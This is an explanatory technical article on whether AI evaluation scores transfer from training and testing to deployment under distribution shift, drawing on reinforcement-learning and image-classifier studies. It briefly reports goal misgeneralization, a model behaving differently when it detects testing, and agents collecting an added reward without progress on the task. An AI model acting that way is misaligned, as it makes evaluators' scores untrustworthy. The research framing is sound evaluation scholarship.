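# Transfer of reward-based evaluation scores from training to deployment under distribution shift

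## What does it mean for an evaluation score to transfer?

In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), a test result transfers when it carries over to situations outside the test. Developers evaluate a system by running it in a set of situations, scoring what happens in each and averaging the scores. The average describes performance on the test, but developers, buyers and regulators mostly want to know how the system will perform in use, where the situations differ. They therefore read the score as a prediction, which often fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong test results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. How far a score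 transfers depends on what changed between test and use, and on which feature of the score people want to carry over.

### Scenarios, returns and regret

A scenario is one situation in which a system runs and earns a score, such as a game level, a prompt, a software task, or a patient. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The system is called an agent, and its policy π is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and the return is the total reward over a run. Designers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

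Chance affects most runs, so theorists work with the expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in scenario θ. They extend it to a distribution Λ, which gives the probability of each scenario, by averaging again:

V(π; Λ) = average of V(π; θ) over scenarios θ drawn from Λ

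The same notation covers an image classifier, where a scenario is one picture, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. It also covers a language model when a grader scores its answers.

Developers train a system on some scenarios from a training distribution and hold out others for testing. The scenarios that occur in use make up the deployment distribution. An evaluation score estimates expected return over the distribution that supplied the test scenarios. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. All three conditions concern the test data and the distribution they came from, and none concerns the deployment distribution.

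For some systems, the deployment distribution is unclear. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that, for open-ended conversation with language models, anyone can write down a probability distribution over all possible inputs, but doing so is no evidence that future users' inputs will follow it.

Expected return mixes the quality of a policy with the difficulty of the scenarios. Regret separates them. It is the expected return a policy loses against the best policy available on the same distribution:

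G(π; Λ) = (highest V(π′; Λ) over all available policies π′) − V(π; Λ)

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines generalization regret as the shortfall in a test environment that comes from imperfect generalization from the training environment. Researchers more often report the generalization gap, which is training return minus test return. One flaw in this measure, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, is that an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

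### A worked example with two agents

Suppose agents face routine scenarios, where a familiar shortcut leads to the goal, and conflict scenarios, where the shortcut leads away from it. Agent A does excellently on routine scenarios and poorly on conflict scenarios, while agent B does well on both. Evaluators test the agents on 90% routine and 10% conflict scenarios, but deployment is 60% routine and 40% conflict.

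| | Routine | Conflict | Test, 90/10 mix | Deployment, 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.690 |
| Agent B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.848 |
| Best available policy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.935 | 0.890 |

Each mixed score is a weighted average. Agent A's test score, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. A scores higher than B on the test but clearly lower in deployment, although neither the agents nor the scoring changed. A scores 0.07 higher than B in every routine scenario and 0.50 lower in every conflict scenario, so it leads only when conflicts make up less than about 12.3% of the mix. The test's 10% share of conflicts is only a little over two percentage points below that threshold, which a reader couldn't tell from the two test scores alone.

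The bottom row shows regret relative to a policy that matches A on routine scenarios and B on conflicts, assuming such a policy is available. A's regret rises from 0.050 in training to 0.200 in deployment, while B's falls from 0.063 to 0.042. B's return also falls, because deployment is harder for every policy, but it is closer to the best achievable return in deployment than it was in training.

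Real models show the same pattern. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions of 54 language-model benchmarks (standard test sets) by subject and compared 15 models with downloadable weights. Between Science and Art & Sports, 29.5% of model pairs reversed their relative ranking. Changing how much each prompt counts within a single benchmark can also change rankings. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) did this with existing benchmarks and found that models moved by as many as five ranks.

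Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a version of the problem in which the shortcut is a whole mistaken goal. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earn almost the same return in training, because they differ only in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Suppose returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a share α of training mazes distinguish the two goals, and training can stop at any policy within ε of the best return. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but still heads for the corner in deployment. Its loss in deployment exceeds βC, where β is the share of distinguishing mazes in deployment and C is the minimum loss that makes a maze count as distinguishing. The theorem doesn't show whether training will find such a policy, which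 is an empirical question.

### Three sources of error

The distance between a measured score and the performance people care about splits into three parts. Write S for the measured score, E for the evaluation distribution and D for the deployment distribution. V is expected return under the reward that the test scores, and W is expected return under the reward that people actually want, on the same scale. Then

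S − W(D) = [S − V(E)] + [V(E) − V(D)] + [V(D) − W(D)]

The brackets hold, in order, sampling error, the effect of distribution shift, and the gap between the scored reward and the wanted one. The equation is exact because the intermediate terms cancel. Freiesleben and Zezulka arrive at a similar division from the philosophy of measurement. They argue that reading a score on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, as a sign of progress in image recognition requires a generalization inference to similar data, an extrapolation inference to other benchmarks, and a conceptualization inference to the task itself.

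Statistics handles sampling error well. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual form of a guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured value lies within ε of the true one. For a policy fixed before the test and rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) for n independent scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043. The bound holds for any distribution the evaluators draw the scenarios from.

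Evaluators need large samples to detect small leads. If they test agents A and B on separate sets of 1,000 pass-or-fail scenarios, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 0.015, which is more than A's lead of 0.013. They would need roughly 5,000 scenarios per agent for a lead of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A single accuracy figure can blur this distinction. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a random sample of that population. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but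 not for generalized accuracy.

A larger sample does not change the other two parts. Agent A's score would still fall by 0.195 between the two mixes after a million test scenarios. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) concludes that in professional work such as legal research, extra test items make the estimate for the tested operation more precise, but a claim about another office requires a trial there, and a claim about later performance requires later data.

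The gap in reward appears when a test measures something easier to observe than what people want. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) describes a study in which language models assisted health workers. The workers judged the notes written with the model's help to be better, but they did not get better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

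One medical trial allows a rough measurement of the parts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that are now old, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, on ten scenarios written by doctors. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The trial also recruited 1,298 members of the British public, most of whom worked through the scenarios with one of these models. Those participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Each model had answered every scenario 60 times on its own, so random variation in its answers explains little of the drop. Ten scenarios are still a small sample of medicine.

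Raman and colleagues broke the fall in accuracy from 95% to 34% into steps. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with queries that patients wrote lowered accuracy to 83%, and replacing single queries with conversations lowered it to 64%. Distribution shift accounts for these 31 points. The remaining 30 points are the difference between what the model said and what the person concluded, so they come from the gap between the scored outcome and the wanted one. The transcripts support that reading. Bean and colleagues found that the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and that participants often left it out of their final answers. The split is approximate because, as Raman and colleagues caution, the amount credited to each assumption depends on the order in which analysts relax them. The three-part equation has the same property, because changing the reward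 before the distribution could give different shares with the same total.

### Four claims about transfer

Saying that a score transfers can mean any of four things. The first is that the absolute score stays the same, so a system that scores 0.88 on the test also scores about 0.88 in deployment. The second is rank transfer, which means that the better of two systems on the test is also the better one in deployment. The third is that the direction of change carries over, so an update that raises a system's test score also improves it in deployment. The fourth is that the test guarantees a lower bound on performance for every deployment distribution in a stated class.

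An agent's absolute score can stay nearly the same under a shift that changes its ranking. Agent B's return falls from 0.872 to 0.848, which is close enough for many purposes, but the order of A and B reverses.

Models can keep their ranking on new data even when their scores fall. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet by following the original collection procedure, image classifiers scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but stayed in the same order, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. Rankings can also stay nearly the same when the judge changes. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, three AI judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order, with an agreement statistic of 0.955, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their average marks differed by a full point. Two of the judges placed two of the nine models above the mark of 8 on the scoring guide, and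 the third placed none there. A laboratory could therefore use the results to choose the best of the nine models, but not to decide whether any of them was good enough.

How closely model rankings in one setting match those in another varies widely. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests forecasts of what happens when a company changes something, ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as their forecasts of real changes did. The rank correlation was 0.92 (1 means identical order), with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 among six benchmarks for AI agents.

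Direction of change is formally a case of ranking, where the two systems being ranked are the old and new versions of the same system. It deserves separate treatment because developers choose updates by looking at the test score, whereas published rankings mostly compare systems that different teams built. Suppose further training raises agent A's score to 0.97 on routine scenarios and lowers it to 0.20 on conflicts. Its test score rises from 0.885 to 0.893, but its deployment return falls from 0.690 to 0.662. Suppose instead that training raises A's conflict score from 0.30 to 0.35 and leaves its routine score unchanged. Then the test score rises to 0.890 and the deployment return rises to 0.710, so the test shows the correct direction of change even though it still wrongly ranks A above B.

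A model can also improve while its score barely changes. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) considers a model that gets better at questions of a certain difficulty when the benchmark has few or none at that level. The paper proposes measuring the widest gap in difficulty between neighbouring questions as a warning sign.

A lower bound on the score is a more modest claim, but it requires stronger evidence. An average cannot fall below its smallest component, so agent B earns at least 0.80 on any mix of routine and conflict scenarios, and agent A at least 0.30. B has the higher bound, although A has the higher expected return at the 90/10 mix. Someone who fears a change of mix more than a small loss of average performance would therefore choose B on the test data alone. These bounds hold only if deployment contains no third kind of scenario and each agent's average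 score on each kind stays the same as in testing. Allowing for sampling error would lower both bounds somewhat.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution on which a score was measured and the distribution to which the score is applied. For classifiers, *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in the joint probability P(X, Y) of an input X and its correct label Y. That probability is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), how likely each label is given the input, and either factor can change.

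Covariate shift is a change in scenario frequencies alone. Redko and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on a person's office mail and then used on the same person's private mail, where the task is the same but the messages differ. The two-agent example is also a covariate shift. An evaluator who knows the new mix of scenarios can correct for it by reweighting the score on each kind, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes. This works only if every scenario possible in deployment also had some chance of appearing in the evaluation, a condition called overlap. If the test had contained no conflict scenarios, agent A would have scored 0.95, and no reweighting could have recovered the 0.30.

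The outcome for a given input can change even when the distribution of inputs does not. In an example from Redko and colleagues, a user who filtered a mailbox for spam now wants to filter the same mailbox for hoaxes. A label that was right for a message can now be wrong. New unlabelled messages would look the same as the old ones, so a check on the inputs would miss the shift.

Agents that act over many steps can also face changes in transition dynamics, the probabilities with which an environment moves from one state to the next after each action. For example, the same steering from the same position takes a car to a different place on an icy road than on a dry one. Errors accumulate as the agent reaches states it seldom visited in training. Changed dynamics also cause problems for systems that learn their reward function from data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability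 in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, under some conditions, data from one environment leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained in another.

The reward function or the discount factor can change while the environment stays fixed. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the agent should take the 1. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 1.81, so the agent should wait. The policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9 therefore loses nearly half the available value at γ = 0.99.

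Finally, a model that detects it is being tested can behave differently than it would in real use.

Any of these changes can happen gradually, in which case an average score hides the trend. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical case in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, where three agents all average a return of 10 while conditions worsen. One agent's return stays level. Another's starts as the highest of the three and ends as the lowest, which makes that agent a poor choice for a deployment longer than the test.

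The kind of shift affects how methods rank as much as its size does. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed published results on Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic hand. In the original scene, three training methods, VRL3, SGQN and PIE-G, had success rates of about 90%, 89% and 86%, estimated from published learning curves. Under the harder changes of colour, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time, SGQN 32% and VRL3 never. Under the harder changes of camera view, SGQN succeeded 51% of the time, VRL3 22% and PIE-G 16%. The training scores were within four points of one another and did not predict either order.

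## How well do trained agents score in environments they have not seen?

The mildest test of transfer scores an agent on new scenarios from the same source as its training scenarios. For example, developers write a program that generates thousands of levels of a game, train an agent on some of them and score it on others. A harder test changes the transition dynamics, which determine how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Statistical theory gives precise guarantees for the first kind of test, but researchers mostly have to run experiments for the second.

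### Held-out scenarios from the same generator

Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the number of scenarios gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the error ε to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes about 740 independent scenarios. Halving the error takes four times as many. The number of scenarios needed doesn't depend on how many levels the generator can produce or on how complicated the agent is.

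The bound applies to a single policy that the developers fixed before the test. If they instead test 1,000 policies on the same scenarios and keep the one with the highest score, that score is likely to be too high, because some policies will score above their true level by luck. For example, if all 1,000 really succeed half the time and their errors are independent, the best score on 740 pass-or-fail scenarios will average about 56%. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 scores are within 0.05 of the truth, the developers must divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the policies. Each policy then gets δ = 0.00005, for which the formula requires about 2,120 scenarios. The developers can use fewer scenarios by choosing the winner on one set of 740 and scoring it again on a fresh 740. The second score is unbiased, but the winner may not be the best of the 1,000.

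Training is also a form of selection, on a much larger scale. The algorithm keeps whatever adjustments raise the reward on the training scenarios, including some that work only because of accidental features of those scenarios, so the training score is biased upward. Correcting for this selection with the same method is impractical. A network with 600,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 19.2 million possible settings, and a guarantee that covers them all requires about 2.7 billion training scenarios. That figure is a worst case, and in experiments the gap between training and test scores has closed with far fewer.

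An average score is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. So 1,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a 0.3% failure rate, a system that handles a million requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit of about 4% for the same 1,000 runs.

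Drug-safety researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, so if only 100 of the 1,000 runs involved medical questions, the limit for medical questions is 3%. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, so treating the limit as an estimate can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless readers know how thoroughly the investigators looked. In AI testing, a grader that misses the failures would also produce a count of zero.

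### Early results from CoinRun and Procgen

In 2018 most researchers still trained and tested game-playing agents on the same environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game designed to separate training environments from test environments. The game generates each level from a random seed, and the agent must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train agents with either a small three-layer network or a deeper one, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. They then measured the percentage of levels the agents solved.

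| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Each figure averages 10,000 plays per agent over five repetitions, so sampling error cannot explain a 33-point gap. For both networks, the agents trained on 100 levels had the highest training score and the lowest held-out score, so a developer who chose the training set size by training score would have picked the one that generalized worst.

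The gap between training and held-out scores is a poor way to compare agents. The deeper network trained on 2,000 levels solved more held-out levels than the small one trained on 16,000, even though its gap was about 7 points and the small one's was under 2. A high held-out score also doesn't show which goal an agent is pursuing. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has only learned to move right would reach it too.

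The number of levels needed varies between games. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes scored 12 points lower on new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to 16 games, which they named Procgen. They recommended training on 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy setting, then testing on the generator's full range of levels with no further training. The generator can produce so many levels that almost all of those in the test are new to the agent. The easy setting, which takes less compute, became popular, and *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes 200 levels and 25 million training steps as common practice.

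Cobbe and colleagues found that agents strongly overfit to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where completing one led to the next, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores on a shuffled sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

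In several games, training scores eventually rose as the researchers added training levels, whereas in ordinary supervised learning more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum. A larger training set can therefore improve scores on both the training levels and unseen ones.

### What a Procgen gap measures

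A gap between training and held-out scores doesn't show whether an agent learned anything that works on new levels. Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that researchers should report this gap alongside a random floor. The floor is the score of a policy that chooses uniformly among the 15 actions on the same levels, and it takes minutes to measure. Keshari trained 48 agents, six for each of eight games, on 200 levels each and tested them on 100 held-out levels.

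The study also varied how the agents chose their actions. A trained network assigns a probability to every action. An evaluator can draw an action at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy selection. The two rules turn the same network into two different policies. Held-out scores for five of the games, each on its own scale, show how much this matters:

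| Game | Random floor | Sampling | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, where a robot digs for diamonds, sampling scored five times the floor and greedy selection scored about half the floor. All six agents showed this pattern. In FruitBot, greedy selection did better in all six, so no single correction factor converts sampling scores into greedy ones.

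Keshari suggests that a greedy agent can get stuck repeating a failing sequence of moves that some randomness would break. Another possible cause is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. If a network splits the probability of moving left among three equivalent actions, greedy selection may pick a different move with a lower total probability. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before the agent chose, and scores did not rise significantly in any game. This makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

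Heist shows why the random-play baseline matters. The agent must steal a gem from behind a series of locks, earning 10 for success and 0 otherwise. With sampling, the agents completed about 29% of held-out levels, while random play completed about 32%. The gap between training and held-out scores was 1.54 with sampling and 0.71 with greedy selection. The smaller gap is not evidence that the greedy agents generalized better, because they scored below random play on both sets of levels.

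With longer training, the Heist score rose from 4.42 to 6.94 on training levels but only from 2.88 to 3.00 on new levels. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the number of steps was not the only difference.

Of the seven games other than Heist, sampled policies scored clearly above the floor in five, and results were inconclusive in two. Keshari also examined a shortcut that avoids measuring the floor. It checks how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, on the theory that a policy with an even spread has not finished learning. By the study's thresholds, this check flagged six games, but in four of them the agents were clearly better than random play. Between 32% and 66% of the measured spread was among actions with identical effects.

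Keshari's audit of twelve published Procgen codebases found that eleven test on held-out levels, all by sampling actions for the relevant type of agent. In nine of them, the test code does not set this explicitly, and sampling comes from a default setting or from the training code. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes successive versions of the policy. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, and each codebase treats training and held-out levels alike. But readers often cannot tell which policy produced a score.

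The choice of test levels can also change a conclusion. Procgen picks test levels at random unless the evaluator fixes a seed. Keshari compared the held-out scores of two network designs on Heist, using the same agents on three draws of levels. The p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so an evaluator who used only one draw could have found a significant difference. Keshari recommends testing one fixed version of the agent, stating the action rule, fixing every random seed, choosing the statistical tests in advance and reporting the floor for both sets of levels.

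These agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on held-out levels on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score. The study covers only half of the Procgen games and one training algorithm. Weak training probably doesn't explain the Heist result, since the held-out curve for Heist in the original Procgen paper also ends close to the random floor. The random floor is a lenient standard. Cobbe and colleagues set the zero of their scale using a policy trained without seeing the screen, and on that scale the Dodgeball agents scored slightly below zero, even though they were clearly above the random floor.

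### Changing the dynamics

Researchers have proved limits on how well any method can generalize across environments. In practice, developers often respond with domain randomization, varying a simulator's physics during training so that the agent experiences many versions of it. One would naturally expect an agent to transfer well if its training covered the conditions it later meets.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole. The researchers trained agents with PPO, SAC (which reuses stored experience) and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the environment and plans with it). Five training regimes covered increasingly wide ranges of mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. The researchers then tested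 the agents near the normal physics and in a shifted setting where, for example, mass was 15% to 30% above or below normal.

| Training regime | Mass, as a multiple of normal | Does training cover the shifted tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | No |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | No |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | Partly |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | Yes |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | Yes |

Agents trained in the broad and extensive regimes did not consistently outscore those trained in the narrow and moderate ones in the shifted tests. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, narrow training did well for all three algorithms, even though the shifted conditions were entirely outside the training range. When the test physics were close to normal, narrow training often beat training with no variation, but widening the range further could erase the gain. No algorithm had a consistent advantage.

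Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Wider training exposes the agent to more conditions but makes the task harder to learn and leaves less experience of each condition. Training under every deployment condition therefore doesn't show how well the agent learned to handle them, whereas testing a fixed policy under every condition gives an evaluator results to reweight.

The results have two weaknesses as forecasts. For each setting, the researchers report only the best of their training runs, which overstates what a developer should expect from a single run. They also tested on only 15 sampled environments per setting. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the environments are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average return at 0.35 with 95% confidence. Comparisons between agents are more reliable than this bound suggests, because all the agents were tested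 on the same 15 environments.

Fujimoto and colleagues propose a different design to isolate the effect of a shift on one agent. The agent runs in two copies of a deterministic environment with the same random seeds, and evaluators introduce the shift in one copy partway through. The runs are identical up to that point, so any later difference in return is due to the shift. If evaluators cannot control when the shift occurs, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend forecasting each agent's trend and comparing 99% prediction intervals. In their own tests, they tampered with the images that Atari agents see and replaced members of a team of agents mid-run.

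Agents trained in the exact test conditions can score lower than agents trained elsewhere. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compare this to practising tennis indoors for an outdoor match. They built 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In small versions of the games, they could list every state and calculate the probability of moving from each state to every other. They added random noise to these probabilities, so the game sometimes jumped to a state that the normal rules don't allow. They then tested two groups of agents in the noisy game, one trained in that game and the other trained in the noise-free version.

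In several variants of all three games, agents trained without noise scored higher under noise than agents trained with it. The researchers averaged results over 500 agents and found the pattern with two learning algorithms and two exploration methods. It also appeared when the change was meaningful, such as letting the ghosts in Pac-Man teleport.

The result is consistent with the definition of regret. No policy can beat the best policy for the noisy game, so the agents trained on that game must have fallen short of it. Their scores had levelled off by the end of their 1,000 episodes, but a learning curve can level off well below the optimum. The experiment compares how well agents learn from two environments with a limited amount of practice.

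Bono and colleagues tried to explain the results by comparing what the agents had explored. Both groups had tried nearly the same combinations of state and action when noise-free training won, but each had tried many that the other had not when it lost. This explanation is plausible because an agent cannot learn to handle situations it never met. However, the paper reports positive correlations, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, between the difference in exploration and the advantage of noise-free training. Given how the paper defines these quantities, the correlations should be negative if the explanation is right, so they either contradict the explanation or contain a sign error. Most of the experiments also used simple learners that store a separate value for every state and action, and the paper leaves open whether the effect extends to deep networks.

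### A single held-out task

Many papers test transfer on only a few new tasks, and sometimes on one. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) is a good example of what one task can show because it is unusually careful about its statistics. Metoyer searched for an extra reward that would help agents solve grid puzzles involving keys and doors. Each candidate rewarded the agent for some mix of seeing new views, picking objects up, dropping them and opening or closing things. One search tried 120 candidates at random. The other used an algorithm called CMA-ES to try 120 candidates, concentrating on ones similar to those that had already done well. Each candidate's score was the agent's success rate on two puzzles, averaged over the course of training.

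The search scores showed signs of selection bias. The three best CMA-ES candidates scored 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676 in the search, but each scored 0.096 to 0.179 lower when Metoyer retested it with fresh random seeds. The three best random-search candidates all scored higher on the retest and finished ahead of the CMA-ES candidates. Selection bias can explain the drops but not the gains, so the new seeds may have differed in some other way.

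Metoyer publicly registered the statistical tests before the search began, then evaluated the best reward from each search on a held-out puzzle with several doors. Over 20 training runs per reward, the average success rate was 0.457 for the CMA-ES reward, 0.298 for the random-search reward, 0.064 for a novelty bonus and 0.004 for the task reward alone. All three differences were statistically significant.

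Other comparisons make the win look smaller. By the end of training, the CMA-ES reward had produced agents that reliably solved the held-out puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. An older reward that Metoyer had designed by hand succeeded in all 20. On this puzzle, it rewarded agents for picking up the key and opening the locked door. On one of the two training puzzles, the CMA-ES reward scored higher, with 0.349 against 0.073 for the hand-designed reward, which there responded to any pickup or door. The CMA-ES and random-search rewards were statistically indistinguishable on both training puzzles, so the evidence that one is better than the other comes only from the held-out puzzle.

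That puzzle also barely met the criterion for selection. Metoyer considered four candidates and required that the better of two baseline methods score between 0.05 and 0.85. The better baseline scored 0.053 on the chosen puzzle and 0.045 on another, which failed.

The 20 runs all use the same puzzle, so they show how much results vary between training runs but not between puzzles, for which the sample size is one. With one puzzle, Hoeffding's bound gives an error of 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out no score. Counting wins also shows that one puzzle is too few. If two rewards are equally good, each has an even chance of winning on a randomly chosen puzzle, and one of them would have to win on five out of five before the probability of such a streak fell below 5%.

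Success depended on details of the environment even on a familiar puzzle. Metoyer took one of the puzzles from the search, added an action that collected the extra reward without progress on the task, and retrained agents on it with the CMA-ES reward. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the puzzle fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20.

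## Does a better score on one test mean a better score on another?

A result on a single held-out puzzle is weak evidence about other puzzles. There is much more evidence about image classifiers, because researchers have run many of them on the same pairs of tests. Accuracy usually falls on the second test, but the models mostly rank in the same order. Evidence about language models is newer and more mixed.

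### The ImageNet re-test

By 2019, researchers had spent nearly a decade choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same ImageNet test images. This reuse could have favoured models that happened to suit those images, much as picking the best of 1,000 policies favours lucky ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built the new ImageNet test mentioned earlier, with 10,000 new photographs, and another for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

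Accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10, by 3 to 15 percentage points. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. This is evidence against reuse of the old tests as the cause of the drops, because reuse should have made the newest models gain the least on the new images. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites this study as evidence that rankings do not hold under a modest shift, but the shift mainly lowered scores rather than changing rankings.

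The size of the drop depended on how the researchers picked the images. They showed candidate images to paid workers and recorded how often the workers said an image matched its class. For the main version of the new test, they aimed to match the original on this measure. On another version, made up of the images workers chose most often, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that random error in the workers' choices had made the main version harder than intended. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

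### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same regularity across many more shifts. It plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on the original distribution on one axis and accuracy on a shifted distribution on the other. For satellite images, wildlife photographs, and new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the points lay close to a straight line. Models as different as nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep networks often fell on the same line.

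The fit is better after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

To use it, an evaluator measures some reference models on both distributions, finds a and b, and plugs in a new model's accuracy on the original test. Suppose one reference model scores 70% on the original test and 55% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 80%. The line through them has a = 0.95 and b = −0.37. A new model that scores 80% on the original test should then score about 66% on the shifted one. Real fits use many more than two models, and the scatter around the line shows how far to trust the prediction. If points typically miss the line by 2 percentage points, the prediction cannot reliably rank two models that differ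 by 1 point.

A simple model suggests why a line might appear. Suppose a classifier computes a number for each image and is right when the number is positive. If these numbers are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, accuracy is Φ(μ/s), so Φ⁻¹(accuracy) is μ/s. If a shift reduces μ/s by the same factor for every classifier, the points stay on a line. If some classifiers rely more than others on features that the shift disturbs, the factors differ and the points scatter.

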